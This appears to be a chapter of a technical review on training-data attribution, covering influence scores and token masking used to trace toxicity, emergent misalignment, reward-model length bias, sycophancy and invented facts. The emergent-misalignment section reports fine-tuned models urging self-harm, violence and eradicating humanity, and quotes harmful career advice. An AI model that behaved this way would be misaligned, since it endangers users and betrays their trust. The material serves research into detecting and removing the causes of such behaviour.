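Coalson and colleagues used Detoxify to select the toxic and harmless queries, to tune the threshold, window, limit and penalty, and to score the results. The method may therefore teach the model to avoid what Detoxify rates as toxic, which isn't quite the same as what is toxic. They acknowledge that such classifiers can have demographic biases and miss subtle abuse. If Detoxify rates too many harmless sentences that mention a minority as toxic, the toxic average will contain more of these mentions than the harmless one, and the subtraction will leave them in. The penalty would then teach the model to avoid the group's name. The toxicity benchmarks would not reveal this, because a model that never mentions a group gets a good score.

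Coalson and colleagues also scored the same continuations with a second classifier, trained to detect implicit toxicity such as stereotypes. For Pythia-1B, IF-Guide reduced EMT by a factor of 5.0 when measured with Detoxify, from 0.585 to 0.118, but by a factor of 2.2 when measured with the second classifier, from 0.548 to 0.245. That was still lower than RAD at 0.286 and toxicity filtering at 0.404, so the improvement isn't just an artefact of Detoxify. Implicit toxicity may be harder to remove, or part of the larger reduction may be specific to Detoxify. The two classifiers can't separate these explanations, but human ratings could.

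The same circularity appears in work that doesn't use influence. In *Detoxification for LLM*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) have a language model rewrite toxic training text while keeping its meaning. They use a small model trained on hate speech to identify which tokens to suppress during the rewriting, then choose among several candidates by combining Detoxify's score with similarity to the original. The rewritten data lowered GPT2-XL's TP from 0.42 to 0.18, again as measured by Detoxify. They did not compare their method with IF-Guide.

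### Scores from a smaller model

Scoring one billion tokens with Llama-3.2-1B takes 145 hours on an H100 processor. Batching the gradients and computing mostly in half precision makes this about 2.5 times faster. The rest of the speed-up comes from computing the scores with a smaller proxy model instead of the model to be trained. With Pythia-160M as the proxy and the other speed-ups, scoring the same corpus takes 7.5 hours.

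To test whether the scores transfer, Coalson and colleagues selected tokens with each of their four models and used each selection to train all four. Using another model's scores instead of the model's own changed EMT by at most 0.044, TP by at most 0.045 and accuracy by at most 0.017. These changes are small compared with the total reduction in EMT of 0.44 or more. Perplexity changed by up to 2.7, which is less negligible. Scores from larger models were not consistently better, and those from Pythia-160M often worked about as well as those from Llama-3.2-1B.

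At 7.5 hours per billion tokens, a trillion tokens would take 7,500 hours of processor time, which a large company could easily afford. But Coalson and colleagues consider the method impractical for commercial models with hundreds of billions of parameters, and nobody has shown that such a small proxy would work for models of that size. The largest size gap they tested was between Pythia-1B, which produced the scores, and Pythia-12B, which was fine-tuned using them.

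The proxies also often select different tokens. On average, two models shared only 45% of their selected tokens, though this is far more than the 2% expected by chance. The overlap was somewhat higher between two Pythia models (47%) than between a Pythia model and Llama (42%). Despite these differences, the trained models were about equally harmless. A web corpus contains so much toxic text that many different selections of 20 million tokens seem to work. But a specific error may have only a few hundred sources, and a proxy that missed half of them would be much less useful. The proxy might not even make the same error as the larger model, in which case its gradients would contain no information about the error's source.

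## Contrasting better and worse answers to the same prompt

In the toxicity study, the subtraction did not remove a topic that was more common in the toxic texts than in the harmless ones. Comparing answers to the same prompt avoids this problem. Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to put out a pan of burning oil. There is no single corrected answer to subtract, because many replies would be fine and a harmful one may be wrong throughout. But the model can answer the question ten times, and a person or another model can grade the answers. The method then contrasts the better answers with the worse ones.

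### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow flawed data. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) that the model then told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make money quickly, and advocated eradicating humanity. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), its answers were misaligned 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance. When Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared, so the code alone can't explain it.

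Researchers have since produced the effect with bad advice in many fields and with models that learned to cheat on their training tasks. Domingues and colleagues describe the cause as contested. Some researchers think fine-tuning strengthens a malicious persona already present in the model, others think the model picks up the intent behind the data, and others think the training process itself is responsible.

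It is also unclear how common the effect is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, and stopping training early avoided it in most cases. The measured rates also depend on the grading, which makes different studies hard to compare. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, scored the same outputs with different judge models and cut-offs and got misalignment rates between 3.7% and 12.9%. They also fine-tuned a model on harmless but unpopular aesthetic preferences, and 5.9% of its coherent answers then counted as misaligned.

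### A query gradient from graded answers

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, asked which examples in a harmful dataset contribute most to emergent misalignment. They mainly used OLMo 3 7B, which they fine-tuned separately on three datasets of wrong or unsafe advice about cars, careers and education, each with 5,900 training examples. Others have tried to prevent emergent misalignment by masking individual training tokens, and *Concept Influence* (2026) tests directions for traits such as malice on similar datasets.

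They asked each fine-tuned model 44 questions and sampled ten answers to each. The questions ranged from "If you were ruler of the world, what would you do?" to requests for help in emergencies, including the pan of burning oil. Another language model, Qwen 3 32B, graded each answer from 0 (totally misaligned) to 9 (totally aligned).

These grades determine how much each answer contributes to the query gradient. Paulo and colleagues describe the calculation in words: they subtract the question's mean grade from each grade and use the result as the weight of that answer's gradient. Let $s_i$ be the grade of answer $i$ to a question, $\bar s$ the mean grade of its $K$ answers, and $g_i$ the gradient of the answer's log-probability. For one question, with the sign chosen so that a positive influence score means more misalignment, the query gradient is

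$$g_q = \sum_{i=1}^{K} (\bar s - s_i)\, g_i .$$

The gradients for all the questions are then added up. With two answers, the mean grade is $(s_1+s_2)/2$, so the weights are $(s_2-s_1)/2$ and $(s_1-s_2)/2$, and

$$g_q = \frac{s_2 - s_1}{2}\,(g_1 - g_2).$$

This is the familiar contrast multiplied by half the difference in grades. If one answer says to throw water on the burning oil and gets a 1, and the other says to cover the pan and gets a 7, the query gradient is $3(g_1-g_2)$. Two answers with the same grade contribute nothing. With more answers, the sum is equivalent to comparing every pair:

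$$\sum_{i=1}^{K} (\bar s - s_i)\, g_i = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i<j} (s_j - s_i)(g_i - g_j).$$

Ten answers give 45 pairs, and the pairs with the largest differences in grade count most. Paulo and colleagues intend the contrast to remove what all the answers have in common, such as being in English or giving advice.

However, this contrast works somewhat differently from subtracting a corrected answer, because the model itself produced all the answers. The probabilities of all possible answers to a question add up to 1, whatever the parameters are. Their gradients, weighted by probability, therefore add up to zero:

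$$\sum_y p(y)\,\nabla \log p(y) = \nabla \sum_y p(y) = 0 .$$

If Paulo and colleagues sampled enough answers from the model's unmodified distribution, what the answers have in common would average out even without subtracting the mean grade. If every answer were also either aligned or misaligned, the mean gradients of the two groups would point in exactly opposite directions, as with the two labels of a classifier. With only ten answers, chance variation is large, and subtracting the mean removes part of it. The contrast therefore mainly reduces noise here, whereas contrasting a wrong summary with a corrected one removes a shared component that would remain even if the wrong summary were sampled many more times.

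It would therefore be useful to know whether a plain query gradient, such as the average over the misaligned answers, would have worked as well, but Paulo and colleagues didn't test one. They cite *NICE Data Selection for Instruction Tuning in LLMs with Non-differentiable Evaluation Metric* (Wang et al., 2025), which also computes a query gradient from scores. Its selections outperformed those of methods based on next-token loss. *ROSE* (2025) builds its query from pairs of better and worse answers, and training on the 5% of the data it selected came close to the results of training on all the data. But both methods select useful data for a task, and neither result isolates the effect of the contrast.

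### Removing and keeping bad advice

Paulo and colleagues ranked the training examples in two ways. One uses EK-FAC, and the other uses cosine similarity at the last checkpoint, without the inverse Hessian. Both use compressed gradients of only the small matrices that LoRA fine-tuning added to the model.

They then removed some of the examples, fine-tuned the original model on the rest and measured how often its answers were graded below 3. Each result is an average over 12 runs with different initialisations and data orders. As a baseline, they ranked the examples with WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful text without using the fine-tuned model. The table shows approximate results for career advice, with influence scores computed using EK-FAC.

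| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 45% |
| Random 20% | 45% |
| Most influential 20% | 40% |
| Least influential 20% | 55% |
| Most harmful 20% according to WildGuard | no significant change |
| Least harmful 20% according to WildGuard | 47% |

The ranking clearly contains information that WildGuard's doesn't, but the removal is a weak remedy. A model that gives misaligned answers 40% of the time is hardly safer than one that does so 45% of the time. Every example in the dataset is bad advice, and the remaining 80% is more than enough to misalign the model. Even a random 5% of the data, or 295 examples, produced slightly more misalignment than the whole set.

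Training on small selections shows larger differences. The misalignment rate ranged from 20% to 60% depending on which 5% of the examples Paulo and colleagues kept. They also sorted the examples by influence, divided them into ten equal groups and trained a model on each. Compared with a random tenth, the most influential group raised the rate by 20 percentage points and the least influential group lowered it by 20. The groups in between mostly followed the predicted order, so the scores are useful for ranking more than the most extreme examples.

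The cosine ranking was only slightly worse than EK-FAC. Curvature may matter less for a small fine-tuning dataset with a uniform format than it did for Grosse and colleagues' pretraining data. Ranking the examples by length or training loss had little or no predictive value.

The printed examples suggest what kinds of answers rank as most influential. One of the most influential tells someone with a gap in their CV to claim they were working undercover for an intelligence agency. Another claims that the programming language Go is only used for games and recommends a certificate in typewriting. One of the least influential answers recommends a beginners' course to an engineer with 14 years of experience, and another gives fairly sensible advice about moving into sales. Paulo and colleagues had a language model rate the examples for wrongness, potential harm, the user's vulnerability, subtlety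 and confidence. Wrongness and overconfidence correlated moderately with influence, but selecting examples by these ratings changed the misalignment rate less than selecting by influence did.

Part of the difference may arise because flagrantly bad advice teaches the narrow task faster. After training on the least influential fifth, the model gave bad career advice just under 80% of the time, compared with about 95% after training on the full dataset. The influence scores therefore don't cleanly separate examples that cause broad misalignment from examples that teach bad career advice.

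A text classifier is much better than EK-FAC at picking out harmful examples mixed with good ones. Paulo and colleagues trained a model on equal amounts of good and bad advice. The classifier WildGuard separated the two almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998, compared with 0.9171 for EK-FAC. (The AUC is the probability that a random bad example ranks above a random good one.) Removing the fifth of the data that EK-FAC ranked highest still led to slightly less misalignment than removing WildGuard's top fifth, even though WildGuard's contained more bad advice. In a similar mixture described in the Alignment Forum post *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, a language model judge was the best method. For most other behaviours in that test, no attribution method, including EK-FAC, did better than removing random documents. One such behaviour was telling users that their feelings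 are valid. Fewer than 0.2% of the documents contained "valid" together with "feeling" or "concern", yet removing 10% of the documents didn't make the model say it less often. Methods that work on emergent misalignment may therefore not work on subtler habits.

As in the toxicity study, the same grader shapes the query and evaluates the result. Paulo and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.9 between Qwen's grades and those of GPT-4.1-mini, so the effect is less likely to be peculiar to one judge, though both models could have the same bias. The judge's prompt also contains the sentence "I am worried it might be harmful for humans", a kind of leading phrase that Gupta and colleagues criticise in this field. Removing it didn't change the grades substantially.

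The query and the evaluation also use the same 44 questions. Using only half of them for the query made little difference, although the evaluation still included that half. A better check used queries from only one of three categories: safety, everyday advice, and the model's persona and worldview. The resulting rankings also predicted misalignment on the other two categories, so the method doesn't depend on having seen the test questions.

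Paulo and colleagues repeated the cosine experiments with ten Qwen and Llama models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. All of them became misaligned, unlike in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, perhaps because the studies used different training settings and criteria. But the scores often ranked the examples differently for different models. For car advice, the rank correlations between most models were 0.3 to 0.6, and for the other two datasets some were negative. Two runs of the same model had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. Filtering generally worked best with scores from the model being trained. This is less favorable to small proxy models than the toxicity study's result, where very different selections worked about equally well.

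### Pairs of preferred and rejected answers

The contrast can also be part of the training data. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people see two answers to a prompt and choose the better one. A reward model learns from these choices to score any answer, and developers then train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. If people tend to prefer long or flattering answers, the reward model learns that preference and passes it on to the chatbot. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tried to find the choices responsible.

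Let $r(x,y)$ be the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, with $y^+$ the preferred answer and $y^-$ the rejected one. The loss $\ell$ is the one that Dai and colleagues used for minimal pairs, except that the margin is now a difference between rewards, $m = r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)$. The derivative of $\ell$ with respect to $m$ is $-1/(1+e^{m})$, so by the chain rule,

$$\nabla \ell = -\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}\,\bigl(\nabla r(x,y^+) - \nabla r(x,y^-)\bigr).$$

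Dai and colleagues used this weighted difference as the query gradient, but here it is the gradient of each training example. Anything the prompt contributes equally to both gradients cancels before influence scores are computed.

Reversing a label reverses the direction of this difference and changes its weight to $1/(1+e^{-m})$. If the reward model gives the better answer a reward 3 points higher, the weight is 0.05 with the correct label and 0.95 with the wrong one. Mislabelling this pair therefore makes its gradient about 20 times as long, unless the model has memorised the mistake. Min and colleagues don't normalise their scores, so this extra length helps them find wrong labels.

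Their query is the loss on a validation set of correctly labelled pairs, so the query gradient is also a sum of differences. Write $\Delta$ for the difference in a pair's reward gradients and $w$ for its weight, with $i$ for a training pair and $j$ for the validation pairs. The influence on the validation loss is

$$-\,w_i \sum_j w_j\, \Delta_j^\top H^{-1} \Delta_i .$$

Here a positive score marks a harmful pair, one whose label teaches the opposite of what the validation labels teach.

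The validation set determines what this opposite is. To find length bias, Min and colleagues used Anthropic-HH, a public dataset of human preferences, and selected 2,629 pairs in which people had preferred the shorter answer. To find sycophancy (flattery or undue agreement with the user), they selected 171 pairs in which GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged the preferred answer to be less sycophantic.

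For training, they took 15,000 other pairs and reversed 6.56% of the labels in the length experiment to favour the longer answer, and 4.17% in the sycophancy experiment to favour the more sycophantic one. They then fine-tuned Llama-3-8B as a reward model and checked whether the reversed pairs had the highest influence scores. The baselines were the reward model's confidence in the label, the entropy of its prediction, and two measures of how far a training pair's activations are from those of the validation pairs.

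| Method | Length, AUC | Length, auPR | Sycophancy, AUC | Sycophancy, auPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | 0.800 | 0.237 | 0.711 | 0.121 |
| Confidence | 0.616 | 0.094 | 0.585 | 0.064 |
| Entropy | 0.589 | 0.079 | 0.533 | 0.045 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.576 | 0.082 | 0.560 | 0.052 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.582 | 0.083 | 0.533 | 0.047 |
| Random order | 0.500 | 0.066 | 0.500 | 0.042 |

Influence also detected more reversed labels than GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro at the same rate of false alarms. But those models had a less specific task, because they had to choose the more helpful answer and received only three examples of unbiased choices.

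The method finds reversed labels much better than the baselines, but it also flags many other pairs. At the threshold that catches 80% of the reversed labels in the length experiment, it flags 34% of the other pairs. Those are far more numerous, so only about one in seven flagged pairs has a reversed label. The comparison also omits an obvious baseline. Every reversed label in this experiment favours the longer answer, so one could flag every pair in which the preferred answer is longer. A rough calculation from the shares of short and long preferred answers gives this rule an AUC of 0.64 to 0.70, which is better than any baseline in the table but worse than influence.

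Some of the supposed false alarms were mistakes in the original data. Min and colleagues trained another reward model on the unaltered labels and took the 100 pairs with the highest scores. Four annotators, including two of the paper's authors, compared the answers without seeing the original labels. They disagreed with 47 of the 100 labels in the length experiment, compared with 13 in a random sample, and with 55 in the sycophancy experiment, compared with 33 in a random sample.

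About 50 validation pairs were enough for length bias and 100 for sycophancy, but the pairs had to resemble the training data. With 145 pairs from HelpSteer2, which has different kinds of prompts and uses answers from a newer model, the AUC for length bias fell from 0.800 to 0.620.

### What a judge, a label and an edit hold constant

All the comparisons so far use the same prompt for both answers, but they differ in what else the answers share and in how much information the grade provides.

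| Source of the contrast | Shared by the answers | Free to differ | Information in the grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge grading sampled answers | Prompt and model | Content, wording, style, length | How much better one answer is |
| Person choosing between two answers | Prompt | Content, wording, style, length, sometimes the model | Which answer is better |
| Person editing a faulty answer | Prompt and most of the wording | Mainly the edited words | Where the fault is |

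For tracing a single wrong fact, editing the answer is clearly best. Ladhak and colleagues needed only a few corrected summaries because each correction left almost everything else unchanged. A judge would have to grade many sampled answers for the other differences to average out. The model might also give the same wrong fact in all ten samples, and then the grades would be equal and the contrast would be zero.

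Edits are less suitable for studying broad misalignment, because turning an answer that recommends violence into a good one means rewriting it, which also changes its style and length. A judge can at least grade hundreds of answers cheaply, including many kinds of good and bad ones. Human preference labels cost more and don't show how much better one answer is than the other. The weight in the reward model's gradient doesn't measure this either, because it depends on how well the model already predicts the label, not on how strongly the person preferred the answer.

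### When length enters the contrast

Subtracting the mean grade removes what all the answers share, but not what varies along with the grade. Suppose that an answer's gradient is $g_i = c + h_i a + l_i b$, where $h_i$ measures how harmful the answer is, $l_i$ measures how long it is, and $c$ is common to all the answers. The vectors $a$ and $b$ are the gradient directions for harm and length. Since the weights add up to zero, $c$ disappears and

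$$\sum_{i=1}^{K} (\bar s - s_i)\,g_i = -K\bigl[\operatorname{Cov}(s,h)\,a + \operatorname{Cov}(s,l)\,b\bigr].$$

Length still affects the query whenever it is correlated with the grades. The judge may score long answers higher. If it gives a short answer a 6 and an equally safe long one an 8, the query gradient is $g_{\text{short}} - g_{\text{long}}$, and training examples with brief answers appear to cause misalignment. But an unbiased judge can produce the same correlation if the harmful answers are shorter. This is plausible in the bad-advice study, because the training answers printed in the paper are at most four sentences long, and a model that learned to give bad advice may also have learned to answer briefly.

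Min and colleagues show how strong this effect can be by repeating the length experiment with the other 3,492 validation pairs, in which people had preferred the *longer* answer. The AUC was 0.202, far worse than chance. Reversing that ranking would give 0.798, very close to the 0.800 from the pairs with short preferred answers. People had chosen the preferred answers in both sets for helpfulness, so a query that measured helpfulness should have detected the reversed labels with either set. Apparently the query measured almost only length. That is useful for finding length bias, but someone using the second set to look for bad labels in general would have flagged the good ones.

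Corrections based on such a ranking can overshoot. When Min and colleagues reversed the labels of the highest-scoring 9.84% of pairs and retrained, accuracy on the pairs with short preferred answers rose from 49.9% to 64.1%, compared with 58.5% for a model trained on the original labels. On the pairs with long preferred answers, accuracy fell from 44.9% to 38.1%. Retraining had shifted the model's preference from long answers toward short ones. Even the model trained on the original labels was right on only 49% of the two sets combined, no better than guessing, so we can learn little from the experiment about the quality of a good reward model.

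The same method can help correct the grader. Min and colleagues simulated an expert and a non-expert who weighed correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity differently. The expert penalised verbosity, while the non-expert rewarded it. The non-expert labelled 8,218 pairs, and 432 pairs labelled by the expert served as the query. Min and colleagues used influence to split the non-expert's pairs into a more harmful half and a less harmful half, then fitted new weights that separated the two. The non-expert's agreement with the expert, about 73% at first, rose by 15.8%, while the two distance-based baselines lowered it. The simulation assumes that both graders rate the four qualities identically and differ only in how they weigh them, which is probably untrue of real graders.

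## Scoring and masking individual tokens

A judge grades a whole answer, and the influence scores computed from that grade apply to whole training examples. Neither shows which words are responsible, and a single score for a document can hide the effect of one decisive word among hundreds of others. Yu and colleagues measured how much this matters using models trained on facts they had invented, so they knew which training data the facts came from.

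### Invented facts with known sources

The experiments use Qwen3.5-4B, an open language model with 4 billion parameters, fine-tuned on two kinds of invented facts. The first kind says that a function always returns the same value. For example, f7 returns v7 for every input, and both names are new tokens added to the model's vocabulary. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the training documents, which are 109 to 170 words long and span seven genres, such as cheat sheets and test files. The query is a phrase like "The output of f7(67) is". No document on f7 contains this wording or uses this input, so the model can't answer by completing a memorised sentence.

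The second kind is a rule for sending objects to one of two queues, Cedar or Birch. A suitcase might go to Birch if it has a red strap, whether or not it is torn, locked or heavy. The query describes a differently named object, such as a valise, with a combination of properties that no training document shows. Since there are only two possible answers, some correct answers are guesses. Models were right 69% of the time when trained on three documents per rule and 96% of the time when trained on 50.

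Yu and colleagues varied the number of documents per fact from 1 to 50. For the functions, they also built a version with one distractor for every real document. Each distractor is a single line, such as "The output of g7(42) is v7", that copies the query's format and ends in the same answer but is about a different function. They measured recall at $N$, where $N$ is the number of documents per fact. With the 50 facts used in the main experiments, a random ranking scores 0.02, or 0.01 with distractors.

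### Repetition and distractors

TRAK's recall fell from 0.88 with one document per function to 0.07 with 50, and EK-FAC's fell from 0.70 to 0.45. With distractors, TRAK's recall was almost zero at every $N$ and EK-FAC's averaged 0.06. No gradient-based method exceeded 0.32 on the routing rules. BM25 scored 1.00 on both tasks and 0.96 with distractors, because the query and its source documents share a rare word such as "f7" or "strap".

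Repetition may not explain the whole decline. In its standard form, TRAK compresses each gradient to 4,000 numbers. With about 127,000 numbers, its recall fell only from 0.97 to 0.51, so compression causes much of the standard version's decline. Training was also fixed at about 1,000 steps, so the model saw each document 200 times when a fact had one document and four times when it had 50. The weakest methods didn't get worse with repetition, and recall for plain gradient dot products rose from 0.01 to 0.11.

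A method that ranks a distractor highly may measure its influence correctly and still lose recall. Training on the distractor "The output of g7(42) is v7" plausibly makes v7 more likely after "The output of f7(67) is", since the format and the answer are the same. Subtracting a different answer, such as v8, would not help, because the distractor plausibly makes v7 in particular more likely. The reference would have to be the same answer to a question about g7. Yu and colleagues instead changed how the training tokens are scored, and did not test references.

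### Log-odds instead of log-probability

A model that has learned a fact predicts it confidently, and confident predictions have small gradients. Let $p$ be the probability that the model gives to a token in a training document, and let $\lambda = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$ be the token's log-odds. Then $p = 1/(1+e^{-\lambda})$, so $\log p = -\log(1+e^{-\lambda})$. Differentiating with respect to $\lambda$ gives

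$$\frac{d \log p}{d\lambda} = \frac{e^{-\lambda}}{1+e^{-\lambda}} = 1-p, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \nabla \log p = (1-p)\,\nabla\lambda .$$

The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is $-\log p$, and its gradient contains the same factor, $1-p$. A token's cross-entropy and log-odds gradients point in the same direction, but the cross-entropy gradient is 1% as long at $p = 0.99$ and half as long at $p = 0.5$. So when a document's gradient is a sum over tokens, the words that state a well-learned fact contribute almost nothing, while a surprising word unrelated to the fact contributes at nearly full strength.

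The correction uses $\nabla\lambda$ for every token of the training document. If the query is a single token, using $\nabla\lambda$ for the query too only multiplies every document's score by the same number. The improvements reported below all come from applying the correction to the training documents.

Log-odds compare a token with all its alternatives at once. If $z_j$ is the logit of token $j$ and $y$ is the token that actually occurs, then

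$$\lambda = z_y - \log\sum_{j\neq y} e^{z_j}, \qquad \nabla\lambda = \nabla z_y - \sum_{j\neq y}\frac{p_j}{1-p_y}\,\nabla z_j .$$

The weights $p_j/(1-p_y)$ add up to 1, so the second term is a probability-weighted average over the competing tokens, which serves as a reference. If "Scotland" has a probability of 0.6, "Wales" has 0.3, and all other tokens together have 0.1, then "Wales" makes up three quarters of the average, and the log-odds gradient is close to an explicit contrast between the two names. If "Wales" had only 0.01 and "Scotland" still had 0.6, the weight of "Wales" would be 0.025, and what "Scotland" shares with other British place names would mostly remain in the gradient.

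A token's log-odds gradient has the same direction as its ordinary gradient, so switching to log-odds only changes how much each token counts within its document. It adds no new contrast for any single token and can't replace a reference chosen to match the error.

Using log-odds instead of cross-entropy also changes what the score means. An influence function estimates what would happen if a training example carried slightly more weight now. For a document that the model has already memorised, the effect may be very small, and the small cross-entropy gradient is then correct. The log-odds score seems closer to measuring which documents contain what the model learned, but it no longer follows from the derivation of the influence function. Yu and colleagues keep the curvature estimate from the cross-entropy loss and change only the gradients. Retraining is therefore needed to test whether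 the new score identifies causes.

### Keeping the highest-scoring tokens

The second change is to average only the ten highest token-wise scores in each document. This should help when only a few tokens carry the evidence, as an example with made-up numbers shows. Suppose a document has 240 tokens, of which ten carry the evidence and score 4 each, while the other scores vary randomly around zero with a standard deviation of 1. The document's average is about 0.17, which about 25 of 5,000 unrelated documents of the same length would exceed by chance. The average of its top ten scores is 4, compared with about 2.1 in an unrelated document, so the evidence is easier to detect.

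But if the model is 99% confident of those ten tokens, cross-entropy reduces their scores to 0.04. The top ten are then the ten largest random values, which average about 2.1 in both documents. Choosing the top tokens helps only if the relevant ones score highly, which is why the two changes work much better together.

The table shows recall for gradient dot products with 50 facts, 50 documents per fact and a single trained model.

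| Token scores | Functions | Functions with distractors | Routing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, all tokens | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Cross-entropy, top ten | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Log-odds, all tokens | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| Log-odds, top ten | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.47 |

Switching from cross-entropy to log-odds also changes which tokens score highest. In one document about a routing rule, the names of the objects scored highest with cross-entropy, and the document ranked 1,499th out of 1,500. With log-odds, "Cedar" and "Birch" scored highest, and the document ranked 12th. In the function documents, the answer token was 5 to 11 times as common among the top ten tokens as in the full text.

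Without distractors, log-odds alone achieve a perfect score on the functions, so dilution by irrelevant tokens can't have been the main problem there. With distractors, much of the problem is document length. A distractor has about 12 tokens and a real document about 240, so averaging gives one strong token 20 times as much weight in the distractor. When Yu and colleagues summed the log-odds scores instead of averaging them, recall over all values of $N$ rose from 0.05 to 0.85 for gradient dot products and from 0.18 to 0.99 for EK-FAC, without selecting any tokens. Selecting the top ten tokens gave recalls of 0.99 and 1.00. If the documents had similar lengths, the choice between a sum and an average would matter much less.

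The confidence factor $1-p$ also favours the distractors. The model's average token probability was about 0.99 on the real documents and around 0.8 on the distractors, which contain random inputs, so the average factor was roughly 20 to 30 times as large for the distractors. Multiplying the log-odds scores by this average factor again, as TRAK does in its published form, reduced every method's recall with distractors to 0.02 or less.

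### Settings with little or no gain

For the six methods that can score individual tokens and normally use cross-entropy, the two changes together raised average recall across all tasks and dataset sizes by 35 points (TrackStar) to 72 points (gradient dot products). These averages include near-perfect results and some that barely changed. The table compares each method's standard score with its new score for 50 facts, averaged over the number of documents per fact.

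| Method | Functions | Functions with distractors | Routing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient dot product | 0.07 → 1.00 | 0.00 → 0.99 | 0.04 → 0.31 |
| EK-FAC | 0.59 → 1.00 | 0.06 → 1.00 | 0.19 → 0.55 |
| TrackStar | 0.14 → 0.96 | 0.03 → 0.13 | 0.07 → 0.32 |
| TRAK with token scores | 0.62 → 0.87 | 0.00 → 0.67 | 0.07 → 0.06 |
| Standard TRAK (all tokens) | 0.36 → 0.37 | 0.00 → 0.24 | 0.03 → 0.03 |
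| BM25 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

With distractors, TrackStar did slightly worse using only the top ten tokens (0.13) than using all tokens (0.18). TrackStar divides each score by the norm of the document's gradient. Yu and colleagues suspect that this favours short documents, but they did not check. Sindlinger and colleagues blamed the same kind of normalisation for the sentence fragments among their top results.

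The routing rules remained difficult for every gradient-based method. The best one, EK-FAC, found about half the sources, and its recall with ten documents per rule fell from 0.78 to 0.56 as the number of rules rose from 25 to 100. The evidence for a rule is spread over eight worked cases and a sentence that states the rule, so ten tokens may be too few. Larger selections did work better on this task. But someone tracing a real error doesn't know the sources and so can't use them to choose the number of tokens, a limitation Yu and colleagues acknowledge.

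The fine-tuned models are also unusual. Three that were tested on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of general knowledge and reasoning, scored between 20% and 34%, compared with 49.5% for the original model. They had memorised a small collection of text and lost much of their other ability. Log-odds matter most when a model gives its training text a probability close to 1, which is common after many passes over a few hundred documents. A pretrained model is trained on most documents only once or a few times and rarely gives an obscure fact a probability of 99%, so the correction may make less difference for pretrained models.

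Scoring tokens separately is practical but adds computing time, about 45% for EK-FAC with 2,500 documents. With 5,000 documents and 200 queries, the whole run took 39 hours on one A100 processor, compared with six seconds for BM25. The 39-hour run also produced the results for two simpler methods.

### Retraining on a collection of real facts

Yu and colleagues tested whether log-odds help outside their own benchmark using FTRACE-TREX, a collection of 1.56 million training examples made from Wikipedia abstracts. They fine-tuned mT5-small, a model with 300 million parameters, and chose 50 facts that the model got wrong before fine-tuning and right afterwards. Annotations identify 11,522 training examples that state one of these facts. They used each method to select the same number of examples for deletion, then retrained the model eight times without them. The table shows how far accuracy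 on the 50 facts fell compared with retraining on all the data.

| Examples deleted | Standard score | Log-odds | Log-odds, top ten tokens | Share of annotated examples deleted (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 8 points | 40 points | – | 24% |
| EK-FAC | 30 points | 44 points | 46 points | 27% |
| Gradient dot product | 7 points | 22 points | 23 points | 17% |

TRAK improves the most, by a factor of 4.9 before rounding. Its published version already used log-odds gradients and then multiplied each document's score by the average of $1-p$ over its answer tokens. Leaving out that factor produced the whole gain. Choosing the top ten tokens made little difference here, with changes of −6 to +4 points depending on the method and the number of deletions.

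These results support log-odds as a guide to what affects the model, but they don't show that the method finds the source of a particular fact. Deleting all 11,522 annotated examples lowered accuracy by 9 points, while deleting BM25's selection, which contained 76% of them, lowered it by 15. Deleting the gradient-based selections lowered accuracy far more, although they contained far fewer of the annotated examples. It also lowered accuracy on other facts of the same type, such as other birthplaces, by 8 to 15 points.

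A plausible explanation is that mT5's pretraining data already contained many of these facts, and that fine-tuning mainly taught the model how to answer each type of question. The most influential examples would then be those that teach the pattern. Sindlinger and colleagues found similar sentences in their factual test. Deleting such examples to correct one false birthplace would risk making the model worse at birthplaces in general.

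### Masking the tokens that fine-tuning made likelier

Researchers can also use token scores to choose which tokens a model learns from. Coalson and colleagues did this for toxicity with contrastive influence scores. In *TAME*, Masud and Parvez (2026) applied a simpler score to emergent misalignment.

They started from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters that other researchers had fine-tuned on fluent but wrong answers to medical questions. For each of 409,330 answer tokens, they compared the token's log-probability before and after fine-tuning:

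$$s_{z,t} = \log p_{\text{tuned}}(z_t \mid z_{<t}) - \log p_{\text{base}}(z_t \mid z_{<t}) \;\approx\; g_{z,t}^\top\,\Delta\theta .$$

Here $\Delta\theta$ is the change in the parameters from fine-tuning, and $g_{z,t}$ is the token's gradient in the base model. The score requires only forward passes. It resembles the loss difference of Ladhak and colleagues, but they compared a copy trained on faulty outputs with one trained on corrected outputs, whereas this score compares the model before and after the entire fine-tuning.

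This score measures how much the model learned to expect a token, whatever else that learning caused. An influence score in the sense used so far would multiply the token's gradient by $H^{-1} g_q$, where the query $q$ is a misaligned answer. This score uses $\Delta\theta$ in place of $H^{-1} g_q$, so no misaligned answer enters the calculation. Masud and Parvez say that it measures support for a token along the actual update, not the effect of leaving the token out. They rely on retraining to connect the score to misalignment.

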